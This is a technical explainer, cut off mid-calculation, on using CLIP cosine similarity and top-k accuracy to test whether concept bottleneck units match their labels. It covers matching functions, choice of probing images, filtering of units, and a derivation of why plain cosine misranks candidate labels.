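# CLIP cosine similarity and top-k concept accuracy as tests of what a concept bottleneck unit means

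## What a concept unit is and what the two scores ask of it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores a list of human-readable concepts in its input, then predicts the class from those scores alone. For example, a model that sorts photographs of birds by species might score "red head", "spotted wing" and "hooked beak", then use those scores to pick the species. The layer holding the concept scores is the bottleneck, and each of its outputs is a unit. Every unit has a label, so a person who wants to know why the model chose "red-headed woodpecker" can read the labels of the units that contributed most.

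Such a reading is only as accurate as the labels, which two scores help to check. The CLIP cosine score measures how close in meaning the label suggested by a unit's behaviour is to the unit's assigned label. Top-k accuracy measures how often the assigned label ranks among the k best matches in a list of candidates. Both depend on CLIP, a model that compares images with text.

### Why a label can be false

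Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and its usual form. A function g maps an image x to a set of concept values, and a second function f maps those values to the prediction, so the output is f(g(x)) and f never receives the image. They built one such model to grade knee osteoarthritis from x-rays through ten clinical concepts, among them bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and another to tell 200 bird species apart through 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained each concept unit to match its annotations, using radiologists' assessments for the x-rays and the attribute labels that came with the bird photographs. One attraction of the design is that a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that value and get a new prediction.

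However, nothing in the architecture makes a label true. "Bone spur" is a name that a developer attaches to a number. Training adjusts the number to match annotations, and quite different features of an image can produce the same match. Koh and colleagues point out that on a skewed validation set, a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still reach high concept accuracy. This could happen with their own bird data. To remove noise from the annotations, they took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. All training birds of a species therefore share the same concept values, and a unit could in principle score well by recognising the species, regardless of how the wing looks.

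Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for this kind of failure with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. They acknowledge that saliency methods may work poorly on CBMs, so the maps alone are weak evidence. In a second experiment, which did not use saliency maps, they trained x-ray models with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared each with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of that concept. The oracle's error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. When they trained the unit and the final classifier together, the models' error was between 0.44 and 0.50. This is lower than the true concept value allows, so the unit must have carried information about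 the grade beyond the concept it was named for.

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), however, attributes much of this problem to the training data. On synthetic and real images, CBMs learned to use the right parts of the input when the annotations were clearly linked to something visible and the concepts did not always occur together. Whether a label matches its unit therefore needs to be checked for each model, and probably for each unit.

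Good classification does not show that a concept unit means what its label says. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) built bottlenecks from meaningless random projections and still obtained competitive class accuracy. In a post-hoc model, the concept layer is added to a trained network, the backbone, whose weights stay fixed. Their explanation is simplest in the linear case. Suppose the backbone's activations a vary in only m independent directions, so that a = Uz for some basis U and a vector z of length m. Let K random units compute c = Ra, where R is a random matrix and K is at least m. The final classifier can then multiply c by U(RU)⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, to recover a exactly. It can therefore classify as well as the original network, even though a unit labelled "yellow belly" computes an arbitrary weighted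 sum of activations. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also makes the point that predictions may be accurate even when activations do not represent their assigned meanings.

Users of the labels care about concept fidelity, the degree to which a unit responds to the concept its intended label names. Schmalwasser and colleagues define a closely related property for the whole concept layer, calling the layer faithful if it minimises the expected discrepancy between its outputs and the true concepts over images from the actual task. Measuring that directly requires true concept labels for those images, which most datasets lack, so CLIP is used instead.

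### CLIP and the matrix P

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. Training raises the cosine between the embeddings of each real pair in a batch and lowers it for every other combination of an image and a text. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, so every image had one right text and 32,767 wrong ones.

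The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP's training code scales every embedding to length one, so the cosine of two embeddings is their dot product. After training, CLIP can compare any image with any phrase, even one such as "striped fur" for which nobody has annotated any pictures.

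Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this to train a CBM without human concept labels. In outline:

1. A language model, GPT-3 in their case, lists concepts for each class. The prompts ask for the most important features for recognising the class, for things commonly seen around it and for its superclasses. Filters then delete phrases that are too long, too close to a class name, too close to one another or apparently absent from the training images. "A cat" goes because "cat" is a class, and "4 wheels" goes because "four wheels" is already there.
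2. CLIP compares every training image with every remaining concept. The results fill a matrix P with one row per image and one column per concept. Its entries are $P_{i,m} = E_I(x_i)\cdot E_T(t_m)$, where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are the image and text encoders, $x_i$ is an image and $t_m$ a concept text. A column of P is a concept profile: it records how strongly CLIP associates one phrase with each image in turn.
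3. A linear layer on top of the fixed backbone provides one unit per concept. Training adjusts its weights until the unit's activations over the images resemble the matching column of P. The measure of resemblance is a cosine, taken after standardising both lists of numbers and raising them to the third power, which gives the most strongly activating images the most weight. The authors discard units that stay below 0.45 on validation images.
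4. A sparse final layer predicts the class from the units. In their models each class draws on 25 to 35 of them.

For CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, the filters cut one list of 177 concepts to 142. The last filter, which drops concepts whose units fit poorly, removed "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house" and "a wheel". The paper's model for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, has 4,505 units, more than anyone would want to annotate by hand. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes label-free training in much the same way.

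The drawback is that the concept labels are now surrogate labels, produced by a model instead of people. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested whether CLIP's scores separate images that contain a concept from images that do not, and reports failure rates of 40–50%. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that random mistakes can cancel out over many images, but consistent ones do not. If the labelling model always scores "sky" and "clouds" together, a unit trained on the scores for either concept learns a mixture of both.

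Wrong activations occur in practice. Oikarinen and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a strainer that their model classified as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat. The unit "a hat" had an activation of 2.70, and setting it to zero corrected the prediction. They also had crowd workers judge whether the label of each of the 4,505 units fitted the ten images that activated it most. Workers agreed that the label fitted in 76.4% of the ratings, but even on these images they disagreed in 13.5%.

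### The two scores

Both scores start from a candidate vocabulary of M concept texts and the units' activations on N images, called the probing images. The activations of unit j over all the probing images form a vector $q_j$, its activation profile. Each candidate $t_m$ has its own profile $p_m$, a column of a matrix P computed on the same images. A matching function $s(q_j, p_m)$ measures how well the unit's profile fits the concept's. The next section covers the choice of this function, which matters a good deal.

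The intended label of the unit, written $t^*_j$, is the concept that training meant it to represent. Papers often call it the "ground-truth concept". The assigned label $\hat t_j$ is the candidate with the highest match:

$$\hat t_j = t_{\hat m(j)}, \qquad \hat m(j) = \arg\max_{m} \; s(q_j, p_m)$$

The CLIP cosine score compares the two labels as pieces of text and averages over the J units under test:

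$$\text{CLIP cosine score} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \cos\big(E_T(\hat t_j),\, E_T(t^*_j)\big)$$

For top-k accuracy, let $r_j$ be the rank of the intended label when one sorts all M candidates by how well they match unit j, the best match having rank 1. The score is the share of units whose intended label ranks k-th or better:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{J}\,\big|\{\, j : r_j \le k \,\}\big|$$

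Suppose a unit's intended label is "striped fur", but its activations over the probing images fit "a zebra" best, "stripes" second and "striped fur" third. The unit fails at k = 1 and passes at k = 5. It contributes the cosine between the CLIP text embeddings of "a zebra" and "striped fur" to the CLIP cosine score. If the best match were "a traffic cone" instead, with "striped fur" still third, top-5 accuracy would not change, because it depends only on the intended label's rank. The cosine score would probably fall, because it depends only on how close the best match is to the intended label in CLIP's text space. If the intended label ranks first, the unit contributes a cosine of exactly 1 and passes at every k.

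### Three cosines that are easy to confuse

A paper that reports these scores can use the word "cosine" for three separate calculations.

| Cosine | What it compares | Length of the vectors | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text | The CLIP embedding of one image and the CLIP embedding of one concept text | CLIP's embedding size | Fills one entry of P |
| Profile | The activation profile of one unit and the concept profile of one candidate | N, one number per probing image | Ranks the candidates for that unit |
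| Text-text | The CLIP embeddings of the assigned and the intended label | CLIP's embedding size | Gives the unit's CLIP cosine score |

The profile cosine is the only one of these that uses the unit's activations. It treats two columns of numbers as vectors and measures whether they rise and fall over the same images, rather than comparing embeddings in CLIP's space. Other matching functions can replace it, in which case the ranking uses no cosine.

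Results tables report the text-text cosine, which compares the assigned label with the intended one and uses no images. The unit's behaviour affects this score only by determining which label is assigned. A CLIP cosine score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that the units' activations have a 0.9 agreement with their concepts. A unit can fit its intended label poorly, with a low profile cosine, and still contribute a perfect 1 because every other candidate fits worse.

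The thresholds in label-free training also apply to different quantities, so 0.45 and 0.85 are not on a common scale. The 0.45 cut-off for discarding units applies to the cubed version of the profile cosine. The cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.9, for deleting concepts too close to a class name or to each other, apply to text similarities, which Oikarinen and colleagues compute from CLIP's text encoder together with a second, text-only encoder called mpnet.

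### Where the scores came from

The two scores were first used to test descriptions of neurons in ordinary vision networks. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) introduced the procedure above, which computes P, records the activations and picks the best-matching concept, as a way to describe what individual neurons detect. To test these descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng needed neurons whose meaning was already known. They used the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class, so the right description of the "sea lion" neuron is "sea lion".

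They measured the cosine similarity between the description and the class name separately in the text spaces of CLIP and mpnet. They also measured top-1 accuracy, which is how often the description exactly matched the class name, but only when the candidate list contained the right answer. On a network trained on ImageNet, with 20,000 common English words as candidates, the CLIP cosine averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for Network Dissection and 0.71 for MILAN, two earlier description methods. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates, the average rose to 0.99, and top-1 accuracy was 95%. Oikarinen and colleagues later reused the evaluation to check the cubed cosine from their training procedure, again on class neurons.

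Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026), in *CI-CBM*, applied the scores to bottleneck units to test whether units from earlier training phases keep their meaning as training continues. Their model is a label-free CBM that learns new classes in successive phases without keeping the old images. They computed P with CLIP on the test images, ranked the candidates by the plain profile cosine, and reported the CLIP cosine score and top-5 accuracy. The candidates were the model's own final concept list, which had 872 phrases for CIFAR-100 and 1,700 for TinyImageNet.

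Oikarinen and Weng used the scores to test a method for labelling neurons, so a wrong description counted against the method. Javadi and colleagues use nearly the same formulas to test the units, and take the labelling method as given. A mismatch may then come from a unit that has lost its concept, but it may also come from the matching function, from errors in P or from a near-synonym elsewhere in the candidate list.

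The intended label is also less well supported for a label-free unit than for a class neuron. A class neuron for "sea lion" learned from photographs that people had labelled as sea lions, while a label-free unit for "striped fur" learned from image-text scores, and nobody confirmed that the high-scoring images show striped fur. If CLIP supplies the scores for both training and testing, a unit that has copied one of CLIP's mistakes can pass. Javadi and colleagues separate the two roles to some extent. By default, they train the units on scores from SigLIP, a related image-text model, and use CLIP only for the evaluation. A high score then shows that the units agree with a second model of the same general kind, but the test still involves no human judgement of the concept.

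## Preparing the test: reference label, images and matching function

Before computing either score, an evaluator has to choose which text counts as the correct label for each unit, which units to average over, which images to use and which matching function will rank the candidate labels. Each choice can change the scores even if the model stays the same. When Oikarinen and Weng changed only the matching function, top-1 accuracy rose from 15.9% to 95.0%.

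### The reference label

Both scores need a reference text for each unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) objects to tests of this kind, using MILAN as its main example. MILAN's developers asked crowd workers to describe the images that most activate a neuron, then measured how close the generated description came to the workers' description in a text-embedding space. This assumes that every neuron has a single correct description and that someone can find it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng doubt this for many real neurons. Some are polysemantic (they respond to several concepts), and others respond to a graphical pattern that has no name. For such neurons, they would rather measure directly how well a description fits the activations, without a reference text.

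This objection largely does not apply to a bottleneck unit, because the unit has an intended label. The developer chose "striped fur" before training, trained the unit to match it, and prints the phrase in every explanation that the model gives. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng themselves count the concept neurons of a CBM among the units with known ground truth, alongside the output neurons of a classifier. Even if a unit responds to many unrelated things, we can still determine whether its intended label fits it better than the other candidates do.

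However, the design fixes only the intended label. The assigned label is still a single phrase, chosen from a list to stand for everything the unit does. If a unit trained on "striped fur" responds to both stripes and dry grass, the test assigns whichever candidate fits better, and neither score records the other response. "Ground-truth concept" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the intended label, which is closer to a specification. A mismatch shows that another candidate fits the activations better than the specified one, but not that the unit detects that other concept.

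Rewording the intended label changes both its concept profile and its text-text cosine, because CLIP gives even "a hat" and "hat" different embeddings. For a label-free model, the safest choice is the exact phrase used in training. Models trained on human annotations may not have a usable phrase. For example, the bird dataset CUB names its attributes in the form "has wing color:blue". If an evaluator rewrites this as "a blue wing", the test result depends partly on that wording.

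The list of intended labels should be saved with the model, since running the pipeline again may produce a different list. When Oikarinen and colleagues reran GPT-3 and their filters for ImageNet, they got 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. Class accuracy was almost the same, 71.89% against an average of 71.95%, but the concepts behind individual decisions could be quite different.

### Which units enter the average

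The developer of a label-free CBM may drop its worst units before anyone evaluates it. Oikarinen and colleagues chose their 0.45 cut-off for a unit's fit by hand, as a good sign that the unit is interpretable. When they trained models without this filter, the CIFAR-10 model had 147 units instead of 142, and the ImageNet model had 4,462 instead of 4,380. Class accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the accuracy whether a developer has dropped any units.

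The effect on an average score is easy to work out. Let f be the share of units removed, and let $S_{\text{kept}}$, $S_{\text{removed}}$ and $S_{\text{all}}$ be the average score of the kept units, the removed units and all units together. Since $S_{\text{all}} = (1-f)\,S_{\text{kept}} + f\,S_{\text{removed}}$,

$$S_{\text{kept}} - S_{\text{all}} = f\,(S_{\text{kept}} - S_{\text{removed}})$$

The filter raises the reported score if the removed units would have scored below the rest, and the gain grows with the share removed, f. In the CIFAR-10 model, the filter removes five of 147 units, so f is 3.4%. If the remaining 142 had a top-5 accuracy of 90% and the five removed units would all have failed, the accuracy over all 147 would be 86.9%.

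That is a small correction, but other models lose many more units. *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space* (2026), which uses a concept bottleneck to discover new image categories, applies a lower cut-off of 0.35 and still keeps only 65–92% of its concepts, depending on the dataset. At 65%, again assuming that every removed unit would have failed, a top-5 accuracy of 90% among the kept units would be 58.5% over all units. The CLIP cosine score would change less, because even unrelated labels get a fairly high cosine. If the kept units averaged 0.92 and the removed ones 0.70, removing 35% would raise the score from 0.843 to 0.92.

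These are close to worst cases, because the filter measures how well a unit fits its intended label, while the scores depend on whether some other label fits better. The 0.45 rule deletes a unit with a fit of 0.40, though its intended label might well have ranked first. We can only find out by scoring the deleted units too, which requires saving their weights.

Whether to count deleted units depends on the question. Someone checking whether to trust the labels in a finished model can leave them out, since they no longer appear in any explanation. A comparison of two training methods should include them, or at least give averages with and without them, because otherwise the method that deletes more of its failures has an advantage. Javadi and colleagues list only filters that check a concept's text, so their averages seem to include badly fitting units and are not directly comparable with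 averages from a pipeline that removes such units.

An evaluator can also apply a threshold during evaluation. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) uses CLIP-Dissect to study vision transformers and adds an adaptive threshold on the similarity score, so that the analysis covers only neurons with a trustworthy label. This makes sense in a study of which kinds of concept appear in which layer. But in a test of concept fidelity, readers most need to know about the units below the threshold, so an evaluator who drops them should at least report how many there were.

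### The probing images

First, the test images must be new to the units. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng ask that the data for evaluating an explanation not overlap with the data that produced it, to avoid overfitting. In a label-free CBM this rules out the training images, on which the optimiser fitted each unit to its concept profile. The validation images are not fully independent either, because training stops when the fit on them starts to fall. The 0.45 filter then selects units using the same images, so some units will have passed partly by luck. That leaves the test split, which Javadi and colleagues use.

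Results for ordinary neurons suggest that what the images show can matter as much as the method. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) labelled the same neurons twice with Network Dissection, once using the dataset ADE20k and once using Pascal. Network Dissection compares the area where a neuron is active with areas that people have marked as containing a concept. Of the 123 neurons that responded strongly on either dataset, 69 received very different labels. Only seven of the 69 were highly active for both labels, so little of the disagreement can be explained by polysemantic neurons that detect two things, each common in a different dataset.

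The CLIP-based method is sensitive to the images too. Oikarinen and Weng reached their 95% top-1 accuracy on an ImageNet classifier with ImageNet validation images and a matching function called SoftWPMI (defined below). For the same neurons and candidates, accuracy was 70.5% with Broden (the annotated dataset built for Network Dissection) and 46.2% with CIFAR-100 training images. An evaluator who saw only the CIFAR-100 result might have concluded that about half the neurons did not represent the concepts in their labels.

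Part of the drop comes from concepts that never appear in the images. Oikarinen and Weng report that CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, yet they used it to name 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons and 22 of 59 bird neurons correctly. In two of their examples, neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron got the right label from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This works because a concept profile has a value for every image, including those without the concept. CLIP gives some dolphin pictures slightly higher heron scores than others, and the neuron's activations rise and fall over the same pictures.

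This is an advantage for a labelling method, as Oikarinen and Weng say, but it makes for weaker evidence about a unit. If "striped fur" ranks first on images that contain no striped fur, the unit's activations match CLIP's scores for faint resemblance to striped fur, and nobody has tested the unit on actual striped fur. A wrong label is also hard to interpret, since 72 of the dog-breed neurons got one even though nearly all of the classifier's neurons could be named correctly with suitable images.

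It therefore helps to check which concepts the probing images contain and to report the scores for absent concepts separately. A filter used by Oikarinen and colleagues could be adapted for this. They average each concept's five highest CLIP scores over the training images and delete the concept if the average falls below a cut-off, which is 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet. The cut-off varies because CLIP gives lower scores to CIFAR's low-resolution images and because larger datasets tend to have higher top-five scores. The filter is only a rough guide to what the images contain. On CIFAR-10 it deleted "legs" and "long legs", even though horses and deer are two of the ten classes. Looking at the five highest-scoring images for a concept takes a few seconds and would catch such cases.

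Even a suitable set of images is only a sample, and when two candidate labels score closely, a few images can decide which one is assigned. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses this by bootstrapping. It draws 100 new probing sets from the original one, with replacement, and labels the neurons of an ImageNet network on each. It compares CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection and suggests that the latter is more stable because it uses the concept's location in the image. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied labels, including abstract ones such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". The same resampling works for bottleneck units and needs no new forward passes, since each new probing set only selects different rows from P and from the recorded activations. A unit whose assigned label changes in a third of the samples should not count as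 a clear pass or a clear failure.

### Five matching functions

Oikarinen and Weng compare four matching functions, and Oikarinen and colleagues add a fifth. The functions differ mainly in how much weight they give to the images that activate the unit most.

Plain cosine gives every image a say:

$$s_{\cos}(q_j,p_m)=\frac{q_j\cdot p_m}{\lVert q_j\rVert\,\lVert p_m\rVert}$$

Rank reorder uses only the order of the concept profile. It makes a copy $q'_j$ of the activation profile and rearranges the values, so that the largest activation goes to the image with the highest CLIP score, the second largest to the next image, and so on. The function is the negative distance between the copy and the original:

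$$s_{\text{rank}}(q_j,p_m)=-\lVert q'_j-q_j\rVert_3$$

For example, if three images have activations (5, 1, 0) and CLIP scores (0.20, 0.30, 0.25), rearranging the activations to match the order of the CLIP scores gives (0, 5, 1). The differences from the original activations are (−5, 4, 1), so the result is minus the cube root of 125 + 64 + 1, or about −5.7. The result would be 0, the maximum, if the CLIP scores ranked the images in the same order as the activations. In practice, the calculation uses the 5% of images that activate the neuron most.

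WPMI, short for weighted pointwise mutual information, starts from a small set $B_j$ of the most activating images, 28 in the experiments. It first turns each row of P into probabilities, as if CLIP had to choose one candidate for the image:

$$\pi_{i,m}=\frac{e^{aP_{i,m}}}{\sum_{m'}e^{aP_{i,m'}}}$$

The constant a controls how sharply CLIP chooses. The score adds up the log probabilities of the candidate over the set and subtracts a penalty:

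$$s_{\text{WPMI}}(q_j,p_m)=\sum_{x_i\in B_j}\log \pi_{i,m}-\lambda\log\bar\pi_m,\qquad \bar\pi_m=\frac1J\sum_{j'=1}^{J}\ \prod_{x_i\in B_{j'}}\pi_{i,m}$$

The first term is high if CLIP assigns the candidate a high probability for every image in the set. The second term penalizes vague phrases, which might have a high probability for almost any set of images. It averages the candidate's probability over the top images of all the units in the layer, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For WPMI, Oikarinen and Weng use a = 2 and λ = 0.6.

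SoftWPMI removes the sharp boundary of $B_j$. Each image belongs to the set with a probability $w_{ij}$, which falls in a straight line from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is 0 for all others:

$$s_{\text{soft}}(q_j,p_m)=\sum_i\log\bigl(1+w_{ij}(\pi_{i,m}-1)\bigr)-\lambda\log\bar\pi_m$$

Here $\bar\pi_m$ uses the same soft weights, and the settings are a = 10 and λ = 1. An image with $w_{ij}=1$ contributes log π, as in WPMI, and an image with $w_{ij}=0$ contributes nothing. In WPMI, a single image can lower the sum without limit if CLIP gives the candidate a probability near zero for that image. In SoftWPMI, the weights of the top hundred images are just below 1, so the top image can subtract at most 6.2 from the sum, since log 0.002 ≈ −6.2, and the hundredth at most 3.5. This makes one odd image among the top hundred less likely to decide the label.

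In both versions of WPMI, the fit between a unit and a candidate also depends on the other candidates, through the denominator of π, and on the other units, through the penalty. Removing units from the test can therefore change the labels of those that remain. With the other three functions, removing units does not affect the fit of a given pair.

Cosine cubed is the measure of fit from label-free training. With a bar marking a profile standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its formula is

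$$s_{\text{cubed}}(q_j,p_m)=\frac{\bar q_j^{\,3}\cdot\bar p_m^{\,3}}{\lVert\bar q_j^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert\bar p_m^{\,3}\rVert}$$

Suppose one image lies three standard deviations above the mean in both profiles and another lies one above. Cubing changes their contributions to the dot product from 9 and 1 to 729 and 1. *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space* gives two reasons for emphasizing extreme values in training. Most concepts are present in only a few images, so the other images mainly add noise, and CLIP's scores may be unreliable where a concept is neither clearly present nor clearly absent. Cubing preserves sign, so images far below the mean in both profiles count as strongly as those equally far above it.

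Oikarinen and Weng tested the first four functions on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, and Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test for cosine cubed. The table gives top-1 accuracy with the 1,000 class names as candidates. The last column gives the average cosine between the assigned label and the class name in mpnet's text embedding space, measured separately with 20,000 English words as candidates.

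| Matching function | CIFAR-100 images | Broden | ImageNet validation | ImageNet validation + Broden | Average accuracy | Average mpnet cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% | 10.38% | 0.258 |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 68.38% | 0.426 |
| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 61.20% | 0.448 |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 76.78% | 0.453 |
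| Cosine cubed | 31.0% | 49.4% | 87.4% | 85.5% | 63.33% | 0.452 |

Plain cosine is far behind the other matching functions on all four sets of images, and SoftWPMI has the best accuracy on each. The order of the others depends on the measure. Cosine cubed is 13 points below SoftWPMI in average accuracy but matches it in mpnet cosine. Rank reorder beats WPMI in average accuracy but has a lower mpnet cosine.

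SoftWPMI's advantage may be smaller for bottleneck units. Oikarinen and Weng chose the settings for WPMI because they worked best on the output neurons of this kind of network, and chose SoftWPMI's rank-based weights because those performed best. The settings suit rare concepts. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the top hundred images can include every sea lion image. A unit for "a green color" might be right to respond to thousands of images, but SoftWPMI would consider only the hundred that activate it most strongly.

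Cosine cubed has a different drawback as a test, because label-free training maximises it. Using it for the ranking therefore tests whether the optimiser achieved its own objective, on new images and perhaps with a new P. That is useful to know, but a second function gives a somewhat more independent answer. Oikarinen and colleagues designed cosine cubed for training because, unlike SoftWPMI, it is differentiable, but evaluation doesn't require a differentiable function. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SoftWPMI to identify which concepts existing neurons represent and cosine cubed to train new concept units.

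### Why plain cosine misranks candidates

Oikarinen and Weng suggest that plain cosine does badly because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. A second cause follows from the formula and is simple to remove.

Let the activation profile q have mean 0, and let the concept profile p have mean μ and standard deviation σ over the N probing images. Because the entries of q add up to zero, subtracting μ from every entry of p leaves the dot product unchanged:

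$$q\cdot p = q\cdot(p-\mu) = N\,\sigma_q\,\sigma\,\text{corr}(q,p)$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of q and corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The lengths are $\lVert q\rVert=\sqrt N\,\sigma_q$ and $\lVert p\rVert=\sqrt N\sqrt{\sigma^2+\mu^2}$. The mean has dropped out of the numerator but not out of the length of p, so dividing gives

$$\cos(q,p)=\text{corr}(q,p)\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\mu^2}}$$

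The correlation measures how closely the unit and the concept rise and fall together. The fraction after it depends only on how much CLIP's scores for that phrase vary compared with their average, and it differs from one candidate to the next.

For CLIP scores the fraction is small, because the scores for a phrase tend to fall in a narrow band well above zero. Suppose a unit has a correlation of 0.80 with its intended label, whose profile has μ = 0.25 and σ = 0.02. The cosine is 0.80 × 0.0797, or 0.064. The unit's correlation with a rival label is only 0.60, but that label's profile has μ = 0.22 and σ = 0.03, so the cosine is 0.60 × 0.135, or 0.081. The rival is therefore assigned although it fits worse, and it would be assigned at any correlation above 0.47. Even a unit that reproduced its intended label's profile perfectly would get the wrong label if its correlation with the rival were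 above 0.59.

Training does not prevent this. Cosine cubed standardises every profile first, so the training objective does not depend on μ or σ, and a unit can reach the best possible value of that objective and still not rank first.

If the activations do not average zero, the bias changes direction. Write $\mu_q$ for the mean of the activation profile. The general formula is

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma\,\text{corr}(q,p)+\mu_q\,\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\mu_q^2}\,\sqrt{\sigma^2+\mu^2}}$$

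When $\mu_q$ is large and positive, the second term in the numerator is much larger than the first, and the cosine approaches $\mu/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\mu^2}$. This limit doesn't depend on the correlation, so every such unit is assigned the same label, the phrase whose CLIP scores vary least relative to their mean. In the example above, the limits are 0.997 for the intended label and 0.991 for the rival, so the unit now gets the intended label, but so would any other unit with a large positive $\mu_q$.

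Oikarinen, Yan and Weng demonstrated this problem on a CBM trained on CUB. They measured how well different functions separate correct unit-concept pairs from incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect, then added 1 to every activation and measured again. The result for plain cosine fell from 0.8985 to 0.0443 in their table (their text gives 99.07% and 0.93%), while the results for every other function did not change. A constant shift doesn't change what a unit detects, because the next layer's bias term can cancel it. They therefore recommend correlation instead of cosine.

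Without the shift, plain cosine did well in their experiments, second only to correlation on average. The formula suggests why this differs from the 10.38% in the table above. Many of their concept profiles were human labels, 1 where the concept is present and 0 elsewhere. If a share γ of the images has the concept, then μ = γ and σ² = γ(1 − γ), and the fraction reduces to √(1 − γ). For a concept in 1% of the images this is 0.995, so the cosine and the correlation are nearly equal for a mean-zero unit. With CLIP scores the fraction was about 0.08 for one candidate and 0.14 for the other. A function that works well with human labels can therefore fail with CLIP scores.

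Subtracting the mean from each column of P and from each activation profile removes the effect. The cosine then equals the correlation, and neither μ nor σ affects the ranking. Centring the columns of P is enough to get the same ranking, because the mean of the activations then shrinks every candidate's score by the same factor. Centring only the activations is not enough, as the example with a mean-zero unit shows. Correlation still gives full weight to the many weakly activating images, so it fixes only one of the two problems with plain cosine. Cosine cubed addresses both, but the published comparison does not separate the effects of standardising and cubing on its lead over plain cosine.

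Javadi and colleagues rank the candidates by plain cosine, and their formulas don't centre either profile. The effect on their scores depends on how much the ratio σ/μ varies across the phrases in their vocabularies. If the ratio is nearly constant and the activations average about zero, the ranking is close to a ranking by correlation. If some phrases have twice the ratio of others, those phrases will be assigned as labels too often. Anyone who has P can check this by computing σ/μ for each column and seeing whether the most frequent wrong labels have unusually high values, or unusually low ones if the activations have a large positive mean. To compare a new model with their published figures, an evaluator would have to use plain cosine too, but can also run the centred version with almost no extra computation.

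## CLIP cosine similarity: how to compute it and what a value means

Once every unit has an assigned label, the CLIP cosine score takes only seconds to compute. The score is harder to interpret, because even unrelated labels have a high cosine similarity in CLIP.

### Computing the score

1. Choose one text encoder and use it for every label. Oikarinen and Weng use the text encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16. A paper that says only "CLIP" leaves out something that matters, since different versions arrange the same texts differently. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, gave five models of the CLIP family the task of finding captions of the same image from text embeddings alone. Mean average precision ranged from 37.7% to 45.1%.
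2. Put both labels in the same form, either bare ("striped fur") or inside the same template ("a photo of striped fur"). Otherwise even a perfect match will score below 1.
3. Scale each embedding to length one. The text-encoding function in OpenAI's released code returns unscaled vectors. Anyone who forgets this step will usually notice, because the dot products come out well above 1.
4. For each unit, take the dot product of the two embeddings. This is the unit's cosine.
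5. Average the cosines over the units, and keep the individual values.

It matters that the cosine is computed for each unit before averaging. Suppose two units have swapped labels, so that the "striped fur" unit is labeled "a long tail" and the "a long tail" unit is labeled "striped fur". If the embeddings were averaged first, the intended and assigned labels would have the same mean vector, and the cosine would be 1 even though both labels are wrong.

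### Why 0.80 does not mean 80% correct

In Oikarinen and Weng's ImageNet test, the same Network Dissection labels, compared with the same class names, score 0.693 in CLIP's text space and 0.295 in the space of mpnet, the text-only sentence encoder. The ranking of the two methods also depends on the encoder, since MILAN scores higher than Network Dissection in CLIP's space (0.708 versus 0.693) but lower in mpnet's (0.279 versus 0.295).

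We can see where a high average comes from by splitting it into two parts. Let A be the top-1 accuracy, S the mean cosine over all units, and w the mean cosine over the units with a wrong label. Every correctly labelled unit contributes exactly 1, so

$$S = A + (1-A)\,w, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad w=\frac{S-A}{1-A}$$

At CLIP-Dissect's 95.0% accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet neurons, the mean cosines are 0.9902 in CLIP's space and 0.9746 in mpnet's. For the 50 neurons with a wrong label, this gives

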